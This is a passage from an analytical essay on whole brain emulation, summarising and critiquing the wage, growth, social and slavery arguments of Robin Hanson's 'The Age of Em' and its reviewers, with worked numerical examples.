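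The savings weaken the main safety argument. Like the language model trained on a diary, a network that matches the recordings may work quite differently inside from the mouse's brain, and so may act differently in a situation the mouse never faced. The connectome check is meant to reduce this problem and make the result more than a simulation, but a connectome still leaves gaps.

In an emulation of a human, the missing details could include those that keep a person kind or sane. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an emulation that is accurate for 30 seconds but learns by rules that engineers chose because they worked well, not because they matched human learning. It would gradually turn into a different kind of mind. Training usually rewards usefulness, so each gap that machine learning fills can make the system more capable without making it more human.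 Leaving out learning would avoid this drift, but the post argues that a mind that lasts a minute would be about as useful as a current language model.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares errors in an emulation's learning rules to long-term drug use. Antidepressants alter emotional processing, and a small genetic difference can measurably affect how someone thinks, so a slightly inaccurate emulation might be recognisable but have a changed personality. The post suggests that it might behave like someone drunk or insane. It also considers training a neural network that needs less compute to imitate a full emulation. The network could imitate the next few seconds of behaviour, but capturing how a person's beliefs change might require training data from running the full emulation through years of experience.

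The post questions whether even an accurate em would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers have studied and tested language models far more than they will have tested the first ems, and can see more of what happens inside the models. Humans are not always trustworthy, and no human has ever woken up as software that others can copy, speed up or edit. This is a fair objection to trusting an em merely because it is human, but people have thousands of years of evidence about human character, and a careful project could choose volunteers with long records of good behaviour. That evidence would be most useful for ems who had not yet changed themselves.

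The post's author expects AI to arrive first and ems to cost far more to run, so sees a use for them mainly if governments agree to pause AI development and the pause lasts long enough to build them. Suppose that takes $T$ months, the pause has a constant monthly risk $h$ of collapsing, and extra money today makes the ems ready $\Delta$ months sooner. The money matters only if the pause would have collapsed during those $\Delta$ months. The chance of this is approximately:

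$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

It is highest when $h=1/T$. The post assumes that ems take 12 months to build and that spending $100 million now saves 0.3 months, which gives:

$$\frac{\Delta}{eT}=\frac{0.3}{2.718\times12}\approx0.9\%$$

Because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, the author lowers this to 0.3%, and puts the chance of a world with both a pause and a use for ems at 1%. Together, these give the $100 million about a 1 in 33,000 chance of making ems available in time. The inputs are guesses, but even if the money saved ten times as many months, the chance would be only about 1 in 3,300.

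## The labour market and growth in The Age of Em, 2016

*The Age of Em* describes the economy that would follow if emulation worked and became cheap, and mostly sets aside how likely emulation is. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson promises to apply "today's standard academic consensus science" to this one unusual assumption, and otherwise to avoid being creative. He starts with physics and engineering, moves on to economics and then sociology, and combines the results into a "baseline" scenario. Where he needs a number, he picks either the most likely value or a simple one. He would expect this scenario if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

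Hanson (2012), in the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, considered only an early period in which employers can copy a mind, run it at any speed or switch it off, but can't merge two minds or extract a part, such as the one that handles music. He also assumed competitive markets with little regulation, because he thinks economists predict those best. *The Age of Em* keeps both assumptions, though it allows small adjustments to minds, which Hanson calls tweaks.

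His economic conclusions depend on six assumptions:

| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| Ems are cheap to copy and run, and enough of them agree to copying | Copying stops early and wages stay well above the cost of hardware |
| Clans compete and governments regulate little | Cartels, minimum wages or limits on copying can hold wages up wherever someone enforces them |
| The cost of an em is proportional to its speed | If speed costs more than that, employers use fast ems only for urgent work |
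| People can tweak minds but not redesign them | Workers become less human, and facts about humans no longer predict what they do |
| Other AI is less than halfway to human ability | Software takes many of the jobs before ems can |
| Factories can quickly make more factories and hardware | Hardware stays scarce, so wages fall more slowly and the economy takes longer to double |

Hanson based the assumption about AI partly on informal conversations with experienced researchers, who typically said that their own specialities had come 5% to 10% of the way to human ability in twenty years. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex, objected that Hanson preferred these conversations to large surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 50 years. Hanson's estimate that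 ems were about a century away relied on a few enthusiasts, and Alexander could find no sign that Hanson had asked neuroscientists.

Alexander also doubted that anyone could forecast a whole society in such detail. Hanson had cited John Watkins, an engineer who in 1900 predicted life a century later, as a successful forecaster. Alexander checked Watkins's 28 predictions and found only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins had expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient, and Alexander saw similar reasoning in Hanson's habit of assuming that competition leads people to adopt the best institutions. This is a good objection to the book's pages on prediction markets or swearing. It is weaker against the wage forecast, which requires only that cheap workers undercut expensive ones. Hanson was fairly modest about the analysis as a whole. He expected it to be useful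 in at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held.

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, wrote on Econlib (2016) that everything depends on which people become ems, and that no standard theory covers this. He argued that if employers copied the most "robot-like" people and treated them as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check random pages, and Caplan judged 80% of their content wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discarded four of the 23 passages and counted 12 disagreements in the remaining 19. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's view that ems would be like robots. Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. The wage argument holds in either case, because docile workers would accept low pay at least as readily as ambitious ones.

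### Why wages fall towards the cost of hardware

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall until people can barely live on them. On Econlib, Caplan called this model "a colossal failure for centuries" at describing biological humans, but agreed that it would apply once people could copy minds like software.

To put numbers on the copying argument from Hanson's 1994 essay, suppose an hour of some kind of work sells for $30, and the hardware for one em, including energy and cooling, rents for $3 an hour. An em who makes a copy gains $27 for every hour the copy works, so other ems make copies too. As more copies offer their services, employers fill the most valuable jobs first and then less valuable ones, and the price of an hour's work drops to $20, $10 and then $5. Copying stops once the price falls below $3, because a new copy can no longer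 cover its rent.

Economists would call the supply of labour nearly flat at $3. At any wage even slightly higher, the number of willing workers can grow as fast as the supply of hardware. If employers want twice as much work, they get twice as many ems at about the same wage. The supply of human labour can't grow this quickly, because a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up and train.

Hardware isn't the only cost. io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* gives Hanson's fuller list, which adds training and whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job. Per hour of work, the wage is:

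$$w=h+\frac{T}{nH}+p$$

Here $h$ is the cost of hardware, $T$ is the cost of training one em, $n$ is the number of trained copies, $H$ is the number of hours each copy works, and $p$ is the extra payoff. Suppose training costs $1 million and each copy works for 10,000 hours. Training then adds $100 to the cost of each hour if there is one copy, and one cent if there are 10,000.

The extra payoff $p$ depends on competition. If only one clan can do a job, it can charge $29 without being undercut. Hanson expects this monopoly power to fade by the time 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and people have found 1,000 useful tweaks. Applying each tweak to each scan gives a million slightly different workers, so most jobs should attract several good candidates. He estimates that almost all wages will then be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, or at most about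 $12 in this example.

Ems who let anyone copy them, whom Hanson called "open source" in his 2012 talk, would push pay down further. They would do any job for anyone who paid for their hardware, so a more skilled em could charge only for the difference in quality.

Competition would also remove most of today's differences in pay. A gifted lawyer earns more than a janitor partly because gifted lawyers are scarce, but an em lawyer would be as easy to copy as an em janitor. Once both cost about $3 an hour, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now. Pay would still vary a little with the cost of training.

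In the passage Caplan quotes, Hanson says that enough ems must be willing to copy themselves and that they must not organise to avoid competing. A cartel that held the price at $30 would be very profitable, but each member could gain $27 an hour by secretly adding a copy. Hanson thinks only strong global coordination and surveillance could prevent such cheating. The second condition seems less likely to hold than the first, because members of a clan trust one another and could act as a single seller.

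### Why the wage share can rise

Low wages don't necessarily leave workers as a group with a small share of income. Hanson expects the share of world income that goes to wages to increase, which can happen if the number of workers grows by more than the wage falls. Suppose a million workers earn $30 an hour in an economy that generates $50 million an hour. The wage then falls to $3, the workforce grows to 100 million, and total income reaches $400 million an hour. The wage share goes from 60% to 75%:

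$$\frac{1\text{ million}\times\$30}{\$50\text{ million}}=60\%\qquad\frac{100\text{ million}\times\$3}{\$400\text{ million}}=75\%$$

These figures are invented, and the result depends on how easily cheap workers can replace other inputs, such as ordinary machines. If a tenfold fall in wages led employers to hire only ten times as many workers, total pay wouldn't change, and labour's share of income would shrink as the economy grew. In Hanson's 2001 growth model, labour's share stays the same however cheap workers become.

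A rising wage share would do little for the ems themselves, because each passes most of its pay to whoever owns its hardware. If an accountant treated the hardware as the employer's equipment and the em as software running on it, the same money would count as income from capital. Similarly, the review on Bayesian Investor argued that instead of calling ems poor, one could just as reasonably call them rich compared with people today, but with high living expenses.

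### Fast and slow workers

Hanson assumes that an em who runs twice as fast costs about twice as much, over a range from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. The hardware does more calculations each second, which a brain model allows because its parts can run in parallel. Memory is an exception. As Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains, a fast em needs about as much memory as a slow one. If $v$ is speed relative to a human, $c$ is the hourly cost of computing at human speed and $m$ is the hourly cost of memory, then:

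$$\text{cost per clock hour}=m+cv\qquad\text{cost per subjective hour}=c+\frac{m}{v}$$

At most speeds the memory term is tiny, so an hour of an em's experience costs about the same however fast the em runs. A job that takes 1,000 subjective hours costs $3,000 whether an em at human speed spends six weeks on it or an em at 1,000 times human speed finishes in an hour. Employers can therefore choose the speed that suits the task.

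An em who controls a tiny, fast machine has to think quickly, while one who steers a supertanker can think slowly. Managers gain a great deal from speed. In Hanson's 2012 example, a firm has 341 people, and every boss supervises four others. The top three levels contain 1, 4 and 16 bosses, who spend much of their time in meetings with one another. The firm can replace all 21 with one em who runs 21 times faster. The hardware costs the same, and the em doesn't need meetings to learn what 20 other bosses are thinking.

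Most ems would run at about 1,000 times human speed, for reasons that have to do with careers and cities. If the economy doubles every month, an em at human speed would see its job change beyond recognition many times over. At 1,000 times that speed, one doubling lasts:

$$\frac{1}{12}\text{ year}\times1{,}000\approx83\text{ subjective years}$$

An em can then work for most of a century before the economy doubles. Ems at this speed have to be within about 15 kilometres of one another to share a virtual room without noticing a delay. Running much faster makes it harder to meet colleagues, because the limit shrinks to about a metre at 16 million times human speed. Fast ems therefore need expensive hardware space near a city centre, a cost that the simple rule about speed leaves out.

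Ems can retire cheaply by running slowly. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at normal speed and has saved $10. If it slows down a thousandfold, its costs fall to ten cents a year, which 1% interest on its savings covers indefinitely. It then experiences about one week every 20 years. Slowing down stops saving money once memory becomes the main expense. Hanson used Grace's figures to estimate that this happens somewhere between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. At his middle estimate, one ten-billionth, an em that had been running since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

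### A thousand clans

Copying makes a small advantage in skill matter a great deal. Suppose one em lawyer drafts 10% more contracts an hour than her nearest rival, who can't charge less than $3 an hour. An hour of the better lawyer's time is then worth $3.30 to a client, so she can charge $3.20 and, with enough copies, win every customer. A human lawyer with the same advantage would soon run out of hours, and the remaining clients would go to the rival.

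Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to the 1,000 or so most productive clans. Everyone would know each clan by a single name, such as John. He compares their members to Olympic gold medallists, billionaires and heads of state. The number 1,000 is a guess. He had suggested 300 in his 2012 talk, and the book also considers a much larger number as a possible variation. More clans would increase competition but would not raise wages. Having too few could raise wages in some jobs, if only one clan was really good at them and the open-source ems were much worse.

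Clans would also change how people invest in skills. Employers could train copies in different ways and keep only the best, as Shulman's superorganisms could. Hanson concludes that ems will want trainees to vary a lot, since one exceptional trainee can be copied to supply the whole workforce, but will want workers to vary as little as possible. Children would be rare because millions of copied workers can share one childhood. The first people scanned would be at the peak of their careers, and later scans would favour young people, who learn more easily.

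Most working ems would be near their most productive age. Humans reach that peak at about 40 to 50, and Hanson puts the peak for ems somewhere between 50 and a few centuries. Some of his evidence is that painters who work by experiment tend to do their best work between 46 and 52, while those who start from a concept peak between 24 and 34. He expects minds to grow more productive with experience for a long time, then become too inflexible to compete. No human has worked for two centuries, so there is no direct evidence for the upper end of his range. If minds become rigid by 70, employers could still copy 50-year-olds, but they would have to replace their workers more often.

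### The economics of spurs

An em who works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen needs hardware for the whole day. A spur needs it only while working. With hardware at $3 an hour, each hour of work costs:

$$\text{8-hour day: }\frac{24}{8}\times\$3=\$9\qquad\text{12-hour day: }\frac{24}{12}\times\$3=\$6\qquad\text{spur: }\$3$$

Hanson puts this saving at a factor of two or three, so he expects spurs to do most of the work and most ems at any moment to be spurs. Giving ems time off at high speed wouldn't achieve the same saving, because an em that takes a week's holiday at 1,000 times its working speed is back in ten minutes but still uses a week's worth of computing.

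In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day. Each morning 1,000 copies start, and each does a two-hour job. Then 999 of them end, and the remaining copy takes the other 22 hours off. Together the copies work 2,000 hours and have 22 hours off, so almost 99% of the hardware bill pays for plumbing.

Hanson estimates the length of a typical spur's life from research on tiredness. Mental performance falls by about 0.1% a minute during work and recovers by about 1% a minute during rest. After an hour a worker has lost about 6% and needs a six-minute break. Employers would therefore design many tasks to last about an hour, and many spurs would live for about that long.

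Spurs save less in jobs where experience matters. A reader of Caplan's review on Econlib asked why anyone would leave an em running after it had finished a task. Hanson answered that in many jobs workers gradually learn about their customers, tools and suppliers. When a spur ends, that knowledge is lost unless the spur writes it down. Managers and salespeople would probably live long lives while surgeons and plumbers made spurs.

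Spurs also have to accept the arrangement. In the comments on *Robin Hanson's Ems*, Hanson said he was relying less on rational choice than on "cultural adaptation", since a culture can press people to accept whatever it needs. That is plausible for ems who grow up among spurs, but the first ems would be copied from humans who did not.

### How fast factories can copy themselves

Today the economy can make machines much faster than it can make people to operate them. Hanson pointed out in 2012 that a worker with 1,000 machines doesn't produce much more than a worker with 500. Once factories can also make workers, as in his 2001 model, growth depends less on innovation and more on how quickly factories can make more factories. Running ems faster adds little to growth by itself, because they need proportionally more hardware.

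In passages of *The Age of Em* that Alexander and Caplan quote, Hanson estimates that factories and machine shops take one to three months to make machines equal in mass, variety and value to their own. Special 3D printers can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. Hanson also cites old designs for systems that would copy themselves almost completely in six to twelve months. He extrapolates from earlier growth modes to get a doubling time of a week to a month, and settles on one month.

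The factory figures don't quite support that choice. Factories also have to make computers, buildings and cooling pipes, as well as whatever the owners want to consume. If factories take a time $T$ to make their own mass and devote a fraction $r$ of their output to new factories, the doubling time is:

$$D=\frac{T\ln2}{r}$$

When half of all output goes into new factories, $T$ of one to three months gives a doubling time of 1.4 to 4.2 months. Doubling every month would require investing 69% of output in new factories, even with the fastest factories in Hanson's range. Hanson expects innovation to shorten these times, so a month isn't impossible, but today's technology suggests slower growth. Even a doubling time of 4.2 months would be about 40 times faster than the present 15 years.

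A more serious problem is that machine shops buy their steel, chips and electricity from others. The time a workshop takes to make its own mass is weak evidence of how quickly someone can open a mine or build a chip plant, and the parts that a 3D printer can't print may be the hardest to make. $T$ should be the time the whole chain of suppliers takes to copy itself.

Bill Woolsey, another of Caplan's readers, asked what all this production would be for, since building computers just to run more free software made no economic sense to him. Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. This explains where most of the spending would go, but not why the economy would keep growing. For it to keep growing, the people and ems who own factories must keep reinvesting most of their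 income. High returns would give them a strong reason to do so, but if they preferred to spend the income, $r$ would fall and growth would slow. If they reinvested only 10%, factories that copy themselves in two months would double the economy only every 14 months.

### Bottlenecks

Caplan called the monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He listed zoning laws, other regulation, natural resources and suitable locations as obstacles, and added that slow biological humans would have to do any essential task that ems did badly. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

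In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry, which obstacles delayed but did not prevent. He added that cities and nations would have a powerful incentive to remove their obstacles, because the first to do so might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling of the economy would require people to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He gave a 1% chance that ems would appear within a century, but at most a one-in-a-million chance that they would then make the economy double monthly. He also predicted that at least 95% of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

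Hanson's reply rebuts the claim that faster growth is impossible, but it doesn't show that growth can be this fast. Caplan's odds seem far too confident, because growth has sped up enormously twice before and he doesn't estimate how much any particular bottleneck would limit it.

Much depends on how well an economy can make do with less of a scarce input. Suppose output depends on land, which nobody can expand, and on everything that factories can make, including hardware for ems. Let $\lambda$ measure how strongly output responds to land. In a standard model of the kind Hanson used in 2001, if owners always reinvest the same share of output, the growth rate of everything factories make falls as the stock $K$ of those things increases:

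$$\frac{g_{\text{later}}}{g_{\text{start}}}=\left(\frac{K_{\text{later}}}{K_{\text{start}}}\right)^{-\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.1, growth is half as fast after ten doublings, so a doubling time of one month has become two months. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, it has become eight months. If production needs a fixed amount of some input per unit of output, the economy can grow only as fast as the supply of that input. A short burst of very rapid growth could therefore still happen despite many obstacles that each have a small effect, but one essential input with no substitute is enough to prevent it.

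Energy would eventually become such an input. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, monthly doubling would make the em economy thousands or perhaps billions of times larger than the human economy within two years (24 doublings multiply an economy by about 17 million). The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much power from the sun as people now use, so an economy that started at today's size and needed energy in proportion to its output would use all that sunlight after about 13 doublings. Ems could get more value from each unit of energy or collect sunlight in space, but at this speed they would have only months to do it. Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two before something else replaces it.

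Other reviewers doubted the forecast more generally. In *Age of Em Criticism*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reported that the economist Tyler Cowen liked the book mainly for its indirect uses, such as commentary on the present world. The Washington Monthly reviewer agreed with Cowen that the predicted world won't happen.

In later work on AI, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) found explosive growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but concluded that regulation and physical bottlenecks ruled out high confidence. Bottlenecks would not protect wages, however. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that scarce inputs push wages down by making each additional worker less productive.

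### When employers can edit minds

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but doubted that the workers would stay human for long. Employers could give an em the equivalent of a stimulant in only the brain regions where it helps, without harming a body. They could also suppress its interest in sex or take control of its sense of reward, and could test changes on copies first, as in Shulman's scenario. Alexander expected ems to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". He suspected that Hanson was keeping people at the centre of a scenario where they were no longer necessary, as writers do when they put human pilots in starfighters.

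In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that many apparent distractions are useful. Breaks raise productivity even among motivated workers. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses, and people who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships. Because these habits helped our ancestors compete, he expected employers to repair and reuse them. He thought ems might lose some interest in art, sex or parenting but were unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely.

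This reply is convincing for managers and others with long careers, but less so for spurs, who would do most of the work. A spur that lasts an hour hardly needs a break, has no career to advance, and leaves any friendships behind when it ends. Hanson's evidence also comes from people whose brains nobody can edit. Breaks help because brains get tired, and tiredness is one of the first things an employer of ems would try to remove.

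The sealed-box assumption would also have to hold through a great deal of research. Scientists running at 1,000 times human speed would have one or two thousand subjective years to study how minds work during an era of a year or two. If they succeeded, Hanson's account of em society would become unreliable long before the era ended.

His wage argument would still hold, and would explain why edits spread. A commenter on Hanson's reply noted that companies would readily switch to an em that did the same work with 10% less processing power. In the earlier example, such an em costs $2.70 an hour to run, and competition soon brings the wage down to about that level, while an em who refused the edit would still have to pay $3 an hour.

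## Society, law and politics in The Age of Em, 2016

Most of *The Age of Em* is about how ems would live. Hanson's usual method is to ask which people today ems would most resemble. Employers copy the most productive people, near-subsistence wages keep ems poor, most workers have lived at least 50 subjective years, and their hardware fills a few crowded cities. Hanson looks up what else goes with each of these conditions among people now and projects it onto ems:

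| Condition | What he expects of ems |
|---|---|
| High productivity | Mostly married, religious, smart, conscientious and up early |
| Poverty | More respect for order, hierarchy and work; less interest in travel, leisure and variety |
| Age | More trust, less lying and crime, weaker gender differences |
| Pressure at work | Swearing, insults and teasing within teams |
| Crowding | More innovation |

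The method only makes sense while em minds stay close to human ones, so Alexander's doubts about edited workers apply to every row.

### Religion and long hours

Hanson expects ems to be religious, partly because he reads the research as showing that religious people are more productive today, so selection for output should favour them. He also argues from history, telling Andy Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that farming communities used religion and pressure to conform to control how people behaved. As people became richer over the last few centuries, they could resist, and attitudes moved back towards those of foragers, who valued leisure, sharing and variety. If em wages fall to near subsistence, the old pressures should work again. Hanson calls this account of history questionable but plausible enough.

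He therefore expects the recent decline of religion and ritual to reverse, perhaps with more group singing. Existing religions could continue, but they would have to decide what counts as a death and who is responsible for a copy's sins.

Hanson also expects ems to work perhaps twelve hours a day, because they would be poor and copied from ambitious people. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. This is roughly twelve hours a day for six days, so humans have worked such hours before.

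Caplan objected on Econlib that income has almost no correlation with conservatism. Rich people tend to be more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones. Hanson answered that he had explained which kind of conservatism he meant, and that he was relying on studies comparing the cultures of rich and poor nations. But those nations also differ in schooling, government and much else, so the comparison can't show that lower income would itself make people religious. Ems would also be poor in an unusual way, with beautiful virtual homes and no illness. They would still depend on whoever rented them hardware, which is the part of poverty that Hanson's argument needs, but the hardware's owners might demand punctual work without caring whether ems prayed.

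The argument from productivity has a different weakness. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.1 with productivity, and both follow a bell curve. The best 1,000 of eight billion people are about 5.3 standard deviations above average in productivity, so on the other trait they should be above average by:

$$0.1\times5.3\approx0.5\text{ standard deviations}$$

If half of all people have the trait today, about 70% of clans would have it. Even a weak correlation could therefore change the population noticeably, but only if it still holds among the best 1,000 people in the world, which nobody has measured. The causes of the correlation may also not apply to ems. If religious people do well because their congregations help them find jobs and stay sober, selecting workers for a virtual office won't favour believers. Clans will also differ greatly in size, so the beliefs of a few founders could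 matter more than any average.

### Cities 30 kilometres across

Hanson's argument about cities starts from the 15-kilometre limit on virtual meetings. A signal has to travel from one em to the other and back before either would have reacted. With a human reaction time of a tenth of a second, an em at 1,000 times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second. In that time light travels:

$$\frac{0.1\text{ s}}{1{,}000}\times300{,}000\text{ km/s}=30\text{ km}$$

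Allowing for the round trip halves that distance. Travelling to meet someone further away is impractical. Alexander notes on Slate Star Codex that a one-hour flight would feel like about forty days to such an em.

People today gain from living near many possible employers, colleagues and customers, but traffic congestion helps to stop cities growing. Ems would also gain from being close together, and they could meet anyone in the city without moving their hardware. Hanson therefore expects their cities to grow until a handful, or perhaps only one, contain most of the population. Pipes carrying iced water in and hot water out would take up about half of the city's volume. Only a few nations would still matter, and each would be little more than a city.

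In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan replied that telecommuting has changed cities little so far, and that virtual beings would lose most of the social reasons for living near one another. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that virtual reality would make remote meetings nearly as good as real ones, but only at short distances. He added that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical work, and that all ems would need buildings and cooling.

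The physics is sound, but signal delay doesn't limit every kind of work as it limits conversation. Between New York and Los Angeles, about 4,000 kilometres apart, a question and its answer would take at least 27 milliseconds, which is 27 subjective seconds for an em running at 1,000 times human speed. That would ruin a meeting but hardly matter for a written message. Hanson also expects employers to copy whole teams together, and a team whose members mostly talk to each other could fit in one building. The size of em cities therefore depends on how often ems need to talk to those outside their team.

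### Fast ems and slow ems

Ems who work together have to run at the same speed, so Hanson expects most of them to settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the one below it. Slow retirees are like ghosts, in that they are all around but know little about current events, and working ems mostly ignore them.

Differences in speed would also split em culture. An em could speed up, visit a faster group and discover a new kind of music. By the time the em had slowed down and told friends about it, the fast group would have moved on. Hanson concludes that speed would mark social class, with faster ems on top, and that ems would see having to slow down as a failure.

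The split in culture follows fairly directly from the difference in speed, but the ranking is less certain. An em can change speed by moving to other hardware, while nobody can change an inherited class, and a slow member of a clan has the same talents as a fast one. Hanson thinks ems will try to impress one another more with clever speech than with fast speech, because anyone can pay for a short burst of speed. Staying fast for years would show that someone valued the em's work, but then the status might come from the job, as it does now.

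### Whether a forecast can be this detailed

The chance of error grows quickly when each prediction depends on the one before. If a chain has ten steps and each is 80% likely to be right given the previous ones, the chance that the last conclusion follows is:

$$0.8^{10}\approx11\%$$

But if the ten predictions don't depend on one another, a reader can expect eight of them to be right. Hanson says most of his predictions are separate in this way. He told Fitch that he almost never combines several details to reach a further conclusion, so readers can reject some and keep most of the book. In the book's *Introduction*, he tells them to skip around. He puts the chance that the forecast is completely accurate below one in a thousand.

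He also includes so much detail because he thinks people who consider the future in the abstract tend towards wishful thinking and moral principles, whereas concrete cases make them consider practical limits. He compares his work to economic history, in which scholars use theory to fill gaps between surviving records. Historians, however, have records to check the theory against. Hanson acknowledges that vivid details can also make a premise seem more plausible without providing any evidence for it.

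His defence is weaker for predictions that share a premise. Nearly everything in the book depends on low wages, strong competition and minds that remain human. If one of these assumptions fails, many predictions fail together, which is why Caplan's belief in robot-like ems led him to reject so much of what he checked. The argument about poverty and religion also depends on several steps of its own. Low wages must make ems dependent, dependence must make them conform, and the group they conform to must be religious.

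### Workers or property

Caplan (2016) thought the central mistake in The Age of Em was about who would own the workers. He argued that most people would not see ems as human, so the law wouldn't either. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so they could pick docile people and keep their copies as slaves. To find out how much an em could do, an owner could run a few dozen copies with their lives at stake, then threaten all later copies with horrible pain if they did less. Caplan expected a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

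In a later post, Caplan (2016) wrote that he thought sympathy prevents a great deal of profitable cruelty, and he expected people to treat ems much like video game characters. Owners would prefer docile slaves because frightening rebellious ones into obedience costs money.

His main historical example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists worked under threat of death and built a bomb quickly. He grants that Soviet and Nazi labour camps usually produced little, but says on Econlib that their main purpose was to crush enemies. Owners elsewhere often added rewards to their threats because they didn't know how much each slave could do. An owner who killed everyone below the 90th percentile of output, for example, would kill 90% of the workforce. Copies of one well-tested person would remove that uncertainty.

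In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights. Owners used full control and frequent threats for work such as rowing galleys, mining silver or picking cotton. In jobs that needed judgement or goodwill, they often let slaves manage the details and keep some income. Other owners let a slave live independently and pay off a debt. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so he thinks lending to free ems would work about as well as owning ems. He also found that docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive.

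He argued that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put the share at about 10% in both the Roman Empire and the US South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) responded in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some statements in the review were wrong. The 10% figure for the South is far too low. The 1860 census counted nearly four million slaves among about twelve million people in the slave states, or roughly a third.

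Hanson's most original argument is that low wages leave little to gain from slavery. In reply to a review, Hanson guessed that a typical em would earn about 10% more than subsistence. If hardware costs $3 an hour, that is a wage of $3.30. An owner who pays no wage still has to pay for the hardware, so the most the owner can gain is:

$$\frac{\$3.30-\$3.00}{\$3.30}\approx9\%\text{ of the em's output}$$

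If guards, sabotage and poor motivation cost more than that, the owner would do better to hire a free em. But Hanson also allows for wages of up to four times the cost of hardware. At $12 an hour, slavery would be profitable even if it reduced an em's output by 70%.

Low profits also don't free ems who begin life as property. In Caplan's scenario, the law treats ems as equipment from the start, so their owners don't have to decide to enslave them and can simply keep them unless there is a reason to let them go. Hanson's argument better explains why free ems would probably stay free than why owned ems would be freed.

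In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson pointed out that the first scans would destroy the original brain. The first people scanned would therefore either expect good treatment or be victims of murder. This makes slavery an unlikely starting point, but he had already conceded that the starting point might not matter for long. If the law allows slavery and someone enslaves even one productive em, copies of that em could fill every job in which slavery is profitable.

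Both men assume that the most productive arrangement will tend to win. They disagree about whether fear makes workers more productive at complex jobs when they can't quit. Hanson cites research on motivating employees and points out that the most productive people alive are not tortured. Caplan correctly replies that this evidence comes from people who are free to leave. But his own evidence is a single case, in which patriotism and scientific ambition may have mattered as much as fear. American scientists had already built a bomb without the threat of execution.

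Supervision would also be difficult. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, noted that a human owner who checked on an em once a day would leave it unsupervised for about three subjective years between checks. Other ems would have to supervise, and Caplan's scenario would require them to be loyal to the owner and harsh towards workers very like themselves.

Hanson and Fitch are closer on docility than they seem in their exchange. Hanson told Fitch that farming made humans more docile, that large organisations have continued this by rewarding conformity, and that the em economy would plausibly take it further. He still expects em workers to be recognisably human.

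### Stolen minds

An em's memories and skills are stored in a file, so a thief who copies the file has a copy of the em. The thief could torture the copy for secrets or put it to work, and the original might never find out. Hanson expects ems to fear this theft more than the end of any one copy, and to respond with moral outrage and charitable campaigns. Stolen workers would earn a thief little, for the same reason that slaves would earn an owner little, but passwords, trade secrets and the skills of a clan with no close rivals would be worth far more.

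For protection, Hanson suggests operating systems whose core programmers have proved secure, and software that limits what each part of a computer can reach. Caplan asked why computer viruses wouldn't trouble ems as germs trouble humans. Large clans would be especially exposed, because stealing any one copy gives a thief most of what the others know. If a clan has a million copies and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is:

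$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}\approx63\%$$

Even an em who has never been stolen has to consider that it might have been. In a strange situation, it can't easily tell whether it is in the real world or in a simulation built to test its loyalty or extract its secrets. Hanson thinks this suspicion would make ems more reliable in unusual situations, since they would behave as if someone were watching.

### Votes and limits on copying

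Copying undermines one person, one vote, because a party could create a thousand voters who run at a thousandth of human speed for the price of one em at human speed. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed, so that a vote would cost about the same however the party divided its hardware. This would require officials to monitor everyone's speed closely, and political power would depend largely on how much people spent on computers. Large clans could also vote together, and Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate politics in many cities and firms.

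Humans would have almost no say under either rule. If there were eight billion humans and a trillion ems at 1,000 times human speed, the human share of votes would be:

$$\text{one each: }\frac{8\times10^9}{1.008\times10^{12}}\approx0.8\%\qquad\text{by speed: }\frac{8\times10^9}{10^{15}}\approx0.0008\%$$

Humans who wanted to prevent this could try to ban ems or cap the number of copies while they still controlled governments. Like a wage cartel, a cap would keep wages up and so tempt people to run extra ems in secret. Hanson thinks the surveillance needed to stop them would be hard to manage. A country that refused to join could gain far more, since its economy would grow 4,096-fold in a year if it doubled every month.

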